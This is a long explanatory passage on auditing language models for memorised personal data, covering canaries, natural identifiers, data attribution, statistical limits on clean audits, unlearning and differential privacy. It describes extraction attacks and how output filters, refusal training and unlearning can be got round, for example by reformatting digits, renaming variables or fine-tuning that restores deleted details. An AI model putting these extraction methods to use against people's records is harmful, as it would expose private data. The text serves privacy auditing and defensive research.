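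How well a model memorises a canary can depend on how often other canaries appear, even when its own number of copies stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, on customers' questions to a bank. They added four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. When every code appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits. When other codes appeared more often, the median for codes that still appeared four times reached the maximum. A real training set contains some records once and others a thousand times, so an audit that gives every canary the same few copies may understate how well the model memorises rare records.

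Measured memorisation also depends on when canaries appear in training, and the effect can go in either direction. In the same bank experiment, the researchers placed all eight copies of each code in the first, middle or last fifth of training. When the size of the weight adjustments stayed constant, median exposure rose from 3.7 bits for early codes to 13.3 for late ones. When the adjustments shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs, median exposure fell from 8.8 bits for early codes to 1.3 for late ones. A developer who added canaries near the end of such a run would see little memorisation even if the model had memorised many earlier records.

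Exposure depended most on whether the model could copy the secret code from its input. When the customer's question contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the researchers blanked the code out of the question, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to rewrite its customers' emails, and Marta's phone number appears in both the original and rewritten versions of an email. A canary should then appear in both versions too. If the company removes phone numbers from the originals but forgets to remove them from the rewritten versions, it creates the conditions in which the model memorises them best. Canaries whose numbers remain in the originals would not reveal this problem.

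Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and reporting when each canary appeared during training. They caution that their results can't be converted into a risk for real private records. Random codes are a reasonable substitute for identity numbers, but a diagnosis or a family quarrel can be worded in many ways and has no complete list of alternatives to rank it against. Canary audits are therefore most informative about personal identifiers, which are a small part of personal data.

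### When the model is already trained

Canaries must be added to the data before training starts, and normally only the developer can do this. An outsider can hide a code on a web page and hope the developer collects it, but that helps only with future models. Canaries can also make a model slightly worse. In Steinke and colleagues' experiment, they lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A developer might prefer to plant them in a separate test model, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend using the model the company will release, since its privacy is what matters.

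Rossi and colleagues use random strings that are already in the training data, so they don't need to plant any. They call these strings natural identifiers, which include shortened web links, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and hashes, which are fixed-length strings computed from a file to identify it. They found tens of thousands of natural identifiers in The Pile and in Dolma, the public training data of the OLMo models. Even the parts of The Pile reserved for testing, about 0.2% of the total, contained 293.

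Because each type follows a known rule, an auditor can generate any number of new strings of that type. Suppose the auditor finds 300 hashes in a collection that the developer may have used. For each one, they generate 999 new hashes and rank all 1,000 by the model's loss. If training on the real hashes had no effect, about 15 of them (5%) should be among the 50 with the lowest loss in their group. Chance alone would put 40 or more there less than once in a million tries.

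Rossi and colleagues tested the method on Pythia and OLMo models and reported no false positives across many parts of the training data. They also used natural identifiers to audit models trained with differential privacy, and obtained tighter lower bounds on ε than Steinke and colleagues' method did, using fewer strings.

The method has limits as a test for personal data. Natural identifiers are most common in program code and technical forums, and the orchestra's web page probably has none. A positive result could also come from copies of the hash on other sites. And a model that memorised a file's hash may not have memorised the name and address next to it.

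But a phone number has some of the same properties, because much of it is arbitrary. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities could rank Marta's number against other numbers she might have had. If the prompt and her area code reveal the first four digits, 100,000 possible endings remain. A rank of 1 among them would be strong evidence that the model memorised her number, though not that it came from the orchestra's page. If the prompt contains the workshop's fax number, only 100 endings remain, so a rank of 1 would be much weaker evidence.

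In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) propose a way to audit a model using ordinary records. The auditor collects records that were certainly in the training data and others that certainly weren't. Because no coin toss decided which records were trained on, the two groups may differ in date or vocabulary, as in the flawed membership benchmarks. The researchers therefore estimate how well the text alone reveals a record's group, and reduce the measured leakage accordingly.

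The correction gave useful bounds for a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles, with generated text as the comparison group. It works only when the two groups overlap enough. If the text alone almost always reveals which group it came from, the auditor can't tell how much the model leaked.

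## Can data attribution trace an output back to a person's record?

Data attribution starts from something a model has written and works back to the training data. If a chatbot gives out Marta Keller's phone number, she may want to know which page it came from, so that the developer can leave that page out when training future models. Fernando, the engineer who kept getting calls meant for shops, might want to know whether his number was in Google's training data.

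A developer can search the training data for the words in an output, which shows whether the text occurs there. It can also estimate how the output would have changed if the model had not trained on a particular record, which shows whether the record caused the output. These results can differ, because Marta's number may occur in the training data even though the model worked it out from the prompt, and a page can influence an answer without containing it.

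### Searching the training data

Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the search tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index called a suffix array. The software treats every position in the training data as the start of an entry and sorts the entries, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, it goes to where the phrase would appear in that order. If the phrase isn't in the data, the longest partial match is right next to that spot. Doubling the data adds only about one step to a lookup.

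OLMoTrace works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it covers all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. Once the model has written an answer, the tool goes through five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
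2. It keeps the longest and rarest of these, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared distinctive words.

For an average answer of 458 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

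These settings suit a curious reader better than a privacy auditor. If forty pages list Marta's number, the tool may show only ten of them. A run can't continue past a full stop, so an email address may be split at its dots. A number with different spacing won't match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes the same weakness in program code. In its tests, changing the names in a program often made OLMoTrace miss the source of longer passages, because every new name interrupted the match. A developer searching for personal data should therefore try every common way of writing it.

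If Google searched all its training data this thoroughly for Fernando's number and found nothing, it could almost rule out memorisation. Finding the number would be weaker evidence, because a number the model invented can match one in such a large collection by chance. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output.

### Comparing models with and without the record

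The direct way to test for a cause is to train the model again without the record. One such comparison is unreliable, because two training runs on the same data also differ by chance. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore averaged over many models. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a record x as:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

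They measured performance as the share of tokens in x that a model predicted correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same models could be used to score every document. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on its tokens by 65 percentage points. A stock-market notice written from a template scored only 0.04, because models could learn the template from similar notices.

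To trace an output, Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on x changed a model's performance on the output, rather than on x itself. They called this change counterfactual influence. The strongest influences they found were between almost identical articles. In one case, training on an article raised accuracy on an unseen copy of it by 38 percentage points.

### Estimating influence from a single model

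No developer will train a large commercial model 400 times, so researchers try to predict the effect of removing a record from one finished model. Most of their methods build on influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the core formula:

influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(record)

- g(record) is the gradient of the loss on the training record. It has one entry for each weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
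- g(output) is the same list for the output. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the ᵀ indicates this) gives a high score if both texts push the same weights in the same direction.
- H, the Hessian, describes how firmly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the contribution of firmly held weights, which would barely move if one record were missing.

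Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for the record and (3, 1) for the output. Without H, the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the first weight contributes 6 of that. If H is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the score is 6/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.6, and the second weight contributes 2 of that. The first weight might affect grammar, which millions of pages shape, while the second might matter only for the few pages that mention Marta. A positive score means that training on the record probably made the output more likely.

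For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method simplifies it. One widely used method, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that compresses each gradient into a few thousand numbers and estimates H from these. LoRIF compresses the gradients further. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for attribution that also includes methods that follow the course of training instead of using only the finished model.

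### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers usually check these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data and add up the influence scores of the records in each subset. These sums predict which models will do best on a given text. The score is the correlation between the predicted ranking and the real one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

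In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), EK-FAC achieved a correlation of only 0.464 on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, even after averaging over ten models. Chance differences between training runs explain little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. Vary and colleagues show that this noise divides the true correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of noise to real effect and R is the number of runs averaged for each part of the data. Here λ was about 0.39 and R was 5, so the correlation without noise would have been only about 0.48.

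Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC scored 0.39 on a larger Wikipedia collection and took 20 hours to trace 487 texts. LoRIF scored 0.34 and took less than five minutes once the gradients were stored.

These tests leave out much of the data at once, but Marta's question concerns a single page. Li and colleagues also removed 50 records one at a time from a set of 1,024, repeating each comparison with 50 random seeds. The correlation between LoRIF's estimates and the real effects averaged 0.40. If the estimates and effects both follow a bell curve, LoRIF would correctly rank the effects of two random records about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LoRIF could help a developer decide which pages to examine, but it couldn't establish that a particular page caused the leak.

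The team also ran LoRIF on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only to trace their fine-tuning data. Retraining these models many times would have taken too much compute, so the team trained each one for one extra step on the top-ranked records and checked whether the output became more likely. This test measures the effect of seeing a record again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

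### Influential records that don't state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended attribution to the main round of training. The study traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model by searching all 365 million passages it had trained on, using a gradient method called TrackStar. It compared TrackStar with BM25, which matches words without using the model.

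| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| How high it ranked a passage stating the fact (1 = always first) | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average rise in the fact's probability after an extra training step on a top-ranked passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result from full retraining, though for only four generated texts. Removing the records its gradient method ranked highest raised the model's loss on those texts more than removing the records BM25 ranked highest.

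In one of Chang's examples, the model correctly stated that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California who shared his first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. A correct statement about a person therefore need not come from a record about them, and the "most influential record" may be about someone else.

Chang and colleagues found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew. The gap may also be smaller for phone numbers, since other people's pages barely help a model guess nine random digits. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) tested attribution on personal data directly, using cases in which a single training record held the leaked information. Existing methods repeatedly selected records that contained tokens with very large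 gradients, even when retraining without those records changed almost nothing. Giving such tokens less weight improved accuracy over the best existing method by 21% to 74% when the output repeated the record's wording, and by 3% to 46% when the model had to reason from the record.

Attribution becomes harder when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of those documents appeared in TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words, as a page with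 Marta's surname might.

Part of the problem is that these methods average over a whole document, although only a few of its tokens matter. Another part is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model gives the next digit of Marta's number a probability of 99%, this factor is 0.01. The digits therefore add less to the page's influence score as the model memorises her number more firmly.

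Yu and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the changes on real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Deletion lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the original version of TRAK and by 40% with the factor removed, so the original version had missed many of the documents that the model's accuracy depended on.

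### One address on forty pages

Suppose forty near-identical pages list Marta's home address. A model trained on all forty completes the address with a probability of 95%, and a model trained on none of them almost never produces it. Removing any one page before training leaves the probability at 95%. A developer who tested the pages one at a time could therefore truthfully report that none of them had any measurable influence, even though the model had memorised the address and anyone could extract it.

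Training on random parts of the data, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. A random quarter of the data that left out one of the pages would still include about ten of the other 39. The chance that it would include none of them is 0.75³⁹, or about 1 in 75,000. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in their data, counterfactual memorisation fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. In extraction attacks, by contrast, models reproduce repeated text more readily.

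Adding up the pages' scores doesn't help either. According to *Bergson*, the library's methods assume that removing a group of records has roughly the same effect as the sum of removing each one. Here that sum is 40 × 0 = 0, but removing all forty pages would lower the probability by 95 percentage points. The Shapley value is an exact alternative that averages a record's effect over all possible combinations of the other records. It would give each page an equal share, about 2.4 points. But each combination would need its own training run, and forty pages allow more than a trillion combinations.

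A developer can do better by first searching the data for all the copies, then comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them. A request to delete Marta's address also calls for a search for all the copies, because deleting only the page she complained about would leave thirty-nine others, and the next model would probably memorise the address again.

### Scoring records during training

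Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose scoring every record while the model trains. The score at each training step is:

gradient uniqueness = gᵀ × S⁻¹ × g

Here g is the record's gradient at that step, and S summarises the directions in which the other records' gradients point, plus a small constant that makes the calculation possible. The formula resembles the one for influence, but with the same record on both sides. A record scores highly if it moves the weights in a direction that few other records do.

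The researchers add up each record's scores over the whole run and show that the total limits how much anyone can learn from the finished model about whether the record was in the training data. The limit is approximate because the argument treats gradients as if they followed a bell curve.

To save time, they compare each record only with the others in its batch, the small group that the software processes together. On a small GPT-2 model, the method lengthened a training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds. It doesn't require changes to the training data, as canaries do. It also applies to the model that the developer will release, unlike counterfactual memorisation.

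Abdelghafar and colleagues tested the scores by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as spaghetti growing in underwater caves. They gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences. It completed all 20 of the sentences with the highest gradient uniqueness, but only 7 of the 20 with the highest counterfactual memorisation. In two random selections of 20, it completed 5 and 9. The pattern was less regular for a model trained on news articles, which completed 70% of the highest-scoring group but nearly 90% of the next.

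A low score doesn't mean that a record is safe. A model may recite a well-known sentence that scored low because its content was unsurprising. Forty identical pages with Marta's address would also score low under the full formula, because each page pulls in the same direction as the other thirty-nine, capping its score at 1/39 per step. The limit concerns what the model reveals about the use of one particular page, which may be very little even if the model outputs the address. The faster version could score the pages higher because it ignores copies in other batches.

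### Which claims attribution can support

A search of the training data can support a developer's claim that it didn't use the orchestra's page, that it has removed Marta's data from future training, or that a chatbot invented a phone number. Influence scores and gradient uniqueness can help the developer choose which records to try to extract. But neither can support the claim that a model has memorised no personal data, since a memorised record can score close to zero.

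Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the training data. For models such as Gemma, whose weights are public but whose data is not, an outsider can compute a gradient for Marta's page but can't search for its copies or compare it with the other training records. They would have to use membership scores instead, whose error rates are unknown. With a closed commercial model, they can't compute the gradient either.

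Even with open data, gradient methods need a lot of storage. Chang and colleagues used 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for 365 million passages. At the same rate per document, the OLMo data would need about 750 terabytes, whereas OLMoTrace runs on 40 terabytes of disks. Publishing the data also creates a privacy risk, and Liu and colleagues caution that their tool could make personal data easier to find. Anyone could run the same search that shows Marta where the model got her number.

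## How much memorised data can a clean audit miss?

A clean audit is one that finds no memorised personal data. Every tool described so far can give a clean result for a model that has memorised such data, so the result means little until someone works out how much the audit could have missed.

### What zero findings in 1,000 can rule out

Suppose a developer lists the 10 million people whose details appear in its training data. It draws 1,000 of them at random, tries to extract each person's record, and succeeds with none. If the model had memorised a share p of the records and the test never missed one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

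p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

In this population, 0.3% is 30,000 people. For other large samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of people tested. Small samples rule out very little. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) found that guessing alone reproduced none of 39 hard-to-guess canaries, and reported the success rate as at most 7.4%, not as zero. For none out of 58, the reported limit was 5.0%.

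Real tests also miss some of the memorised records they try to extract. The share of memorised records a test detects is its sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 40%, the developer has to divide the limit by 0.4, which raises it to about 0.75%, or 75,000 people. The sensitivity is itself an estimate. A developer who detected 20 of 50 records known to be memorised can be 95% confident only that the sensitivity is above about 28%, and at 28% the limit exceeds 100,000 people.

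This calculation assumes that everyone on the list had the same chance of selection, and that the test works as well on the sampled people as on the records used to measure its sensitivity. It covers only the people on the list, so if the developer compiled the list by searching for phone numbers and email addresses, the limit doesn't apply to someone the data describes only by an illness.

Prompts chosen by hand don't meet these conditions. Testers tend to think of celebrities, colleagues and typical-looking records, while the people most at risk may have rare surnames or details that appear on many pages. Nobody knows how likely the test was to include such people, so nobody can calculate a limit for them. A thousand prompts may also concern very few people. If they cover only 20, the limit would be about 14% even if those 20 were chosen at random and the test were perfect. Skilled testers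 may well find more leaks with their own prompts than with a random sample, but if they find none, they can't say how many remain.

If an audit samples passages instead of people, someone who appears on forty pages is about forty times as likely to enter the sample as someone who appears on one, so the limit applies to passages, not people.

A random sample is also poor at finding rare cases. If the model had memorised the records of 500 of the 10 million people, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. To bring the limit down to 100 people, the developer would have to sample about 300,000 people with a perfect test, or 750,000 with a test that has 40% sensitivity. The developer could instead draw a separate sample from the people most at risk, such as those whose details occur many times in the training data, and report a limit for that group.

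### How often the test misses

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs records that it knows the model has memorised. Often the only such records are those that another attack has already extracted. In the comparison of two attacks on GPT-Neo described earlier, prompting with random snippets of text extracted 2,417 passages, and prompting with the passages' true beginnings extracted 1,799 of them, so the second attack's measured sensitivity is 74%. Its true sensitivity is probably lower, because passages that one attack can extract tend to be easy for others too, and passages that no attack can extract are left out of the calculation.

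A test that accepts only exact copies also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They wanted the total probability that a model would output a passage with at most a few tokens changed. There are too many possible variants to add up their probabilities one by one, and reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

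The method builds the continuation one token at a time, keeping the 20 most probable versions at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final versions that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples, and the sum is never higher than the true probability. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the method found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable, compared with 1.42% with an exact-match test. The exact-match test had therefore missed 45% of the extractable passages. Some passages that the model would never reproduce exactly had a probability of over 85% of coming out almost word for word.

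Sensitivity can be far lower for a chatbot. The standard test detected less than a tenth of the passages that ChatGPT had already produced under another attack. A sensitivity of 7.5% would raise the limit in the example from 30,000 people to about 400,000.

Researchers who want to prove memorisation choose strict matching rules, which make a clean result weaker evidence that a model memorised nothing. Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted books from commercial models, designed their rule to exclude coincidental matches and accept that it may miss genuine ones. A phone number is too short to satisfy the usual 50-token rule. A developer who claims that its model memorised no phone numbers should therefore count any correct number as a possible leak, and then check whether the model could have guessed it.

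### Refusals and filters as masks

Refusal training and output filters change what a model prints, but the memorised text can remain in the weights. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a very strict filter that blocked any token that would complete a short sequence from the training data, making the model choose another. This prevented verbatim copying, but the models still produced near copies, with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" instead of "and". Without the filter, measured memorisation was up to twice as high when near copies were counted as well as exact ones, although the researchers warn that their similarity threshold could count too many near copies or too few.

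They found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests program code. Copilot blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, but it still reproduced a famous function when the prompt used French names for the variables. A filter that looks for the nine digits of Marta Keller's phone number in a row might likewise miss the number if the model put spaces between the digits.

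In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published from both before and after chat training. The earlier version readily reproduced text from books, while the chat version reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the chat version on novels by Haruki Murakami brought back most of the copying. In tests on 81 books, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but fine-tuned commercial models copied passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the copied text came from the models' original training and not from the new task.

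Their best-known figure, that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less reliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words, far below the accepted minimum of about 37. Cooper also objects that the prompts were detailed summaries of the passages, which may have revealed some of the wording. The study's breakdown supports the first objection. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the words counted as copied were in matches of five to nine words, and less than 6% were in matches of 50 words or more. But Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. For one book, *Coraline*, matches of at least 50 words covered 69% of the text.

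A clean audit of a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the model itself, especially if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning to customers.

### When unlearned data comes back

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. It takes much less computation than retraining. One common method reverses the usual training step, so the model becomes less likely to produce the record, and another trains the model to answer "I don't know". A developer might use either to comply with a deletion request, then prompt the model for the deleted data and report that it produced none.

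Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, checked such results using the model's probabilities. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned models until they could reproduce every detail. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records.

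After one unlearning method, a model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense and scored 100% for forgetting. But it had learned to give the correct letters and digits low probability, which a model that had never seen the postcodes would not do consistently. By choosing the least probable letter or digit at each position, the researchers recovered almost 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. The same procedure recovered nothing from a model trained without those people's records. This contrast matters more than the exact percentage, because the test covered only five people. Teaching a model to refuse worked no better. Its forgetting score for birth years was 82% when it could refuse, but only 3% when the researchers made it choose a year.

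An outsider can't repeat this check without seeing the probabilities. Further training can also expose the data, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used further training to test 19 unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails. They asked the model directly for people's details, trained it briefly on 50 examples, and asked again. The table shows the share of details recovered when the developer could identify a fifth of the private data for unlearning. Ranges cover both the data it had identified and the rest.

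| Model | Direct questions | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the emails | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Unlearned by reversing training (gradient ascent) | 0.4–0.5% | 54–55% |
| Unlearned by a gentler variant (NPO) | 0.5% | 57–58% |
| Unlearned by disrupting internal representations (RMU) | 0% | 18–20% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Further training recovered 13.1% from the model retrained without the emails, perhaps because many Enron addresses follow a pattern. It recovered about 40 percentage points more after two of the unlearning methods, although both had passed the direct test. RMU came much closer to the retrained model's result, but the model's score for answering ordinary questions fell from 27 to 8. Even before unlearning, direct questions had missed most of what the original model could reveal.

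Chen and colleagues found the same problem with birth dates and birthplaces in text about fictional authors. Gradient ascent reduced direct recovery to zero, but after further training the model produced 26% of the details it was supposed to have forgotten, compared with 2% for a model that had never trained on them.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes how training a model on loosely related material can bring back deleted text, even when the material doesn't contain that text. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on descriptions of Harry Potter characters restored a passage that a model had unlearned from one of the novels, and in another experiment training on chemistry undid the unlearning of business knowledge. The paper attributes such failures largely to similar sentence structure in the new data and the deleted text. If so, a company that fine-tunes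 a model on its own customer list could restore other people's contact details that the original developer believed it had removed.

Some checks examine a model's internal representations instead of its answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a simple classifier could still read information about forgotten data from these representations. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to reconstruction attacks. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends asking for the same information in several languages and scripts, since a model may output it in one but not another. It argues that such tests can strengthen the evidence but can't certify that the data is inaccessible.

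### How other people's records change the result

Retraining without a record avoids the problems of unlearning it, but can expose someone else's record. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used the membership inference attack LiRA to identify the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 training images. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack detected 1.5% of the full set but only 0.1% of the other 45,000 images. After they removed the 5,000 and retrained, the attack detected 0.6% of the remaining images, rather than the expected 0.1%.

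The measurements are averages over 200,000 models, so chance is not a plausible explanation. An unusual image seems to be less exposed while the data contains similar but stranger images. Once those are removed, it becomes one of the most exposed. The effect is local. For ten newly exposed images, removing 25 carefully chosen others per image produced more than half of the increase in the attack's success.

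Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found similar effects with email addresses. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted addresses, each only once. They then deleted every address that 25,000 fixed prompts could extract and retrained the model, but the same prompts extracted new addresses. The prompts produced no more after four rounds, though the researchers note that other prompts might still have worked. Retraining on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so random differences between training runs don't account for the effect.

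Adding some people's data can be just as harmful to others. A model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one trained on all of them revealed 283. The larger set had more addresses to leak, but those already in the data also became up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

Up to a third of the memorised addresses also could not be extracted in an earlier test but could be after the model trained on later text. In most of these cases, the cause was later text that contained the same names. When the researchers removed later text containing the names in 177 such addresses, all but 10 of the addresses still could not be extracted. An audit might therefore fail to extract Marta's email address today, but the same prompts might succeed after the developer fine-tunes the model on a list of other people called Marta or Keller.

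These experiments used image classifiers and fairly small language models, so the size of the effect in a current commercial model is unknown. Even so, a clean result applies only to the model and training data that the auditor tested. A developer who deletes one person's records or adds a month of new data should repeat the audit for everyone else.

### When tests disagree

A developer who repeats the audit with a different kind of test may get the opposite result. Most membership inference uses loss-based measures, and Che and colleagues prove that these and extraction measures do not limit each other, so a model can score as high as possible on one and close to zero on the other.

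In one experiment, researchers planted secrets so that a model with 410 million parameters would narrow each one down to 256 roughly equally likely candidates. A loss test distinguished the secrets from unseen text perfectly. An attacker allowed 16 guesses per secret found only one of the 16 secrets, which is what guessing at random among the 256 candidates would produce on average. The model had learned something about each secret, but not enough for anyone to recover it reliably.

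Conversely, text can be fully recoverable from a model even when loss-based tests find nothing unusual. Che and colleagues planted leaks, and none of the practical audits they evaluated caught all of them. They conclude that saying a model has "forgotten" something is meaningful only relative to a stated measure. In an unlearning example from Chen and colleagues, a common membership test had an AUC of 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 on an unlearned one, where 0.5 is chance, so it couldn't detect that anyone had tried to remove the data.

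Whether an extraction test or a membership test is better also depends on how easy the information is to guess. When Che and colleagues planted easily guessed canaries, guessing without the trained model reproduced 32% of them, so extracting one would be little evidence that the model had memorised it. Membership tests still worked on those canaries. A correct answer is therefore much stronger evidence for Marta's phone number than for her birth year, which an attacker could hit by luck within a few dozen guesses. For the birth year, comparing probabilities is more informative. A developer making claims about both should run both tests and report the results separately.

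### What a clean result should state

A claim like "we found no personal data" leaves out nearly everything needed to interpret it. The table lists what a developer should state, with an example of each for an audit of phone numbers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | The 10 million people whose phone numbers an automated search found in the training data |
| Sample | 1,000 of them, drawn at random with equal chances |
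| Attack | Prompts with the 450 tokens before each number; any correct number counts, however the model formats it |
| Budget | 1,000 answers per person, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a number that comes out 0.3% of the time |
| Access | The weights, with no refusal instructions or output filter |
| Model version | The exact weights released to customers, and the version from before chat training, with the date of the training data |
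| Measured sensitivity | The same attack detected 200 of 500 numbers that other attacks had already extracted |

If this audit extracted nothing, the model may still have memorised the numbers of about 75,000 people, or about 82,000 after allowing for random error in the measured sensitivity. The developer should report a separate result for each model version, because a clean result for the chat version doesn't make up for a leak in the earlier one.

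Google's report on Gemma 3 omits the number of passages tested and the test's sensitivity, so nobody outside Google can use its clean result to calculate a limit on how much memorised data the test could have missed.

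## Can differential privacy guarantee what tests cannot show?

A test covers only the attacks that someone tried. Differential privacy limits how much each record can influence the model, and a developer can prove that this limit holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. How well this protects Marta Keller depends mainly on what the developer counts as one record.

### The definition

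Take two training sets, D and D′, which are identical except that one contains Marta's record and the other doesn't. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold whichever of the two sets contains the record. S might be all the models that print Marta's number when asked for it. If one in a million models trained without her record would print it by luck, then with an ε of 2, at most about 7.4 in a million models trained with her record would do so, ignoring δ, because e^2 is about 7.4. An ε of 0 means the record has no influence, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. The same limit applies to membership inference. With an ε of 2, no test with a false-positive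 rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate above about 7.4%.

δ is a small extra allowance on top of that factor. A program that published each training record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with an ε of 0, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that follow from the definition of differential privacy. First, nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the finished model unless they go back to the training data. This rules out the main failure of unlearning, where further training on other material brought deleted details back. Second, privacy losses add up over several releases. If a developer trains two models on Marta's record, each with an ε of 2, the limit for both together is 4.

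### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, set out what happens at each training step:

1. The software draws a batch by including each record independently with a small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
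3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a length C if it is longer than that. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
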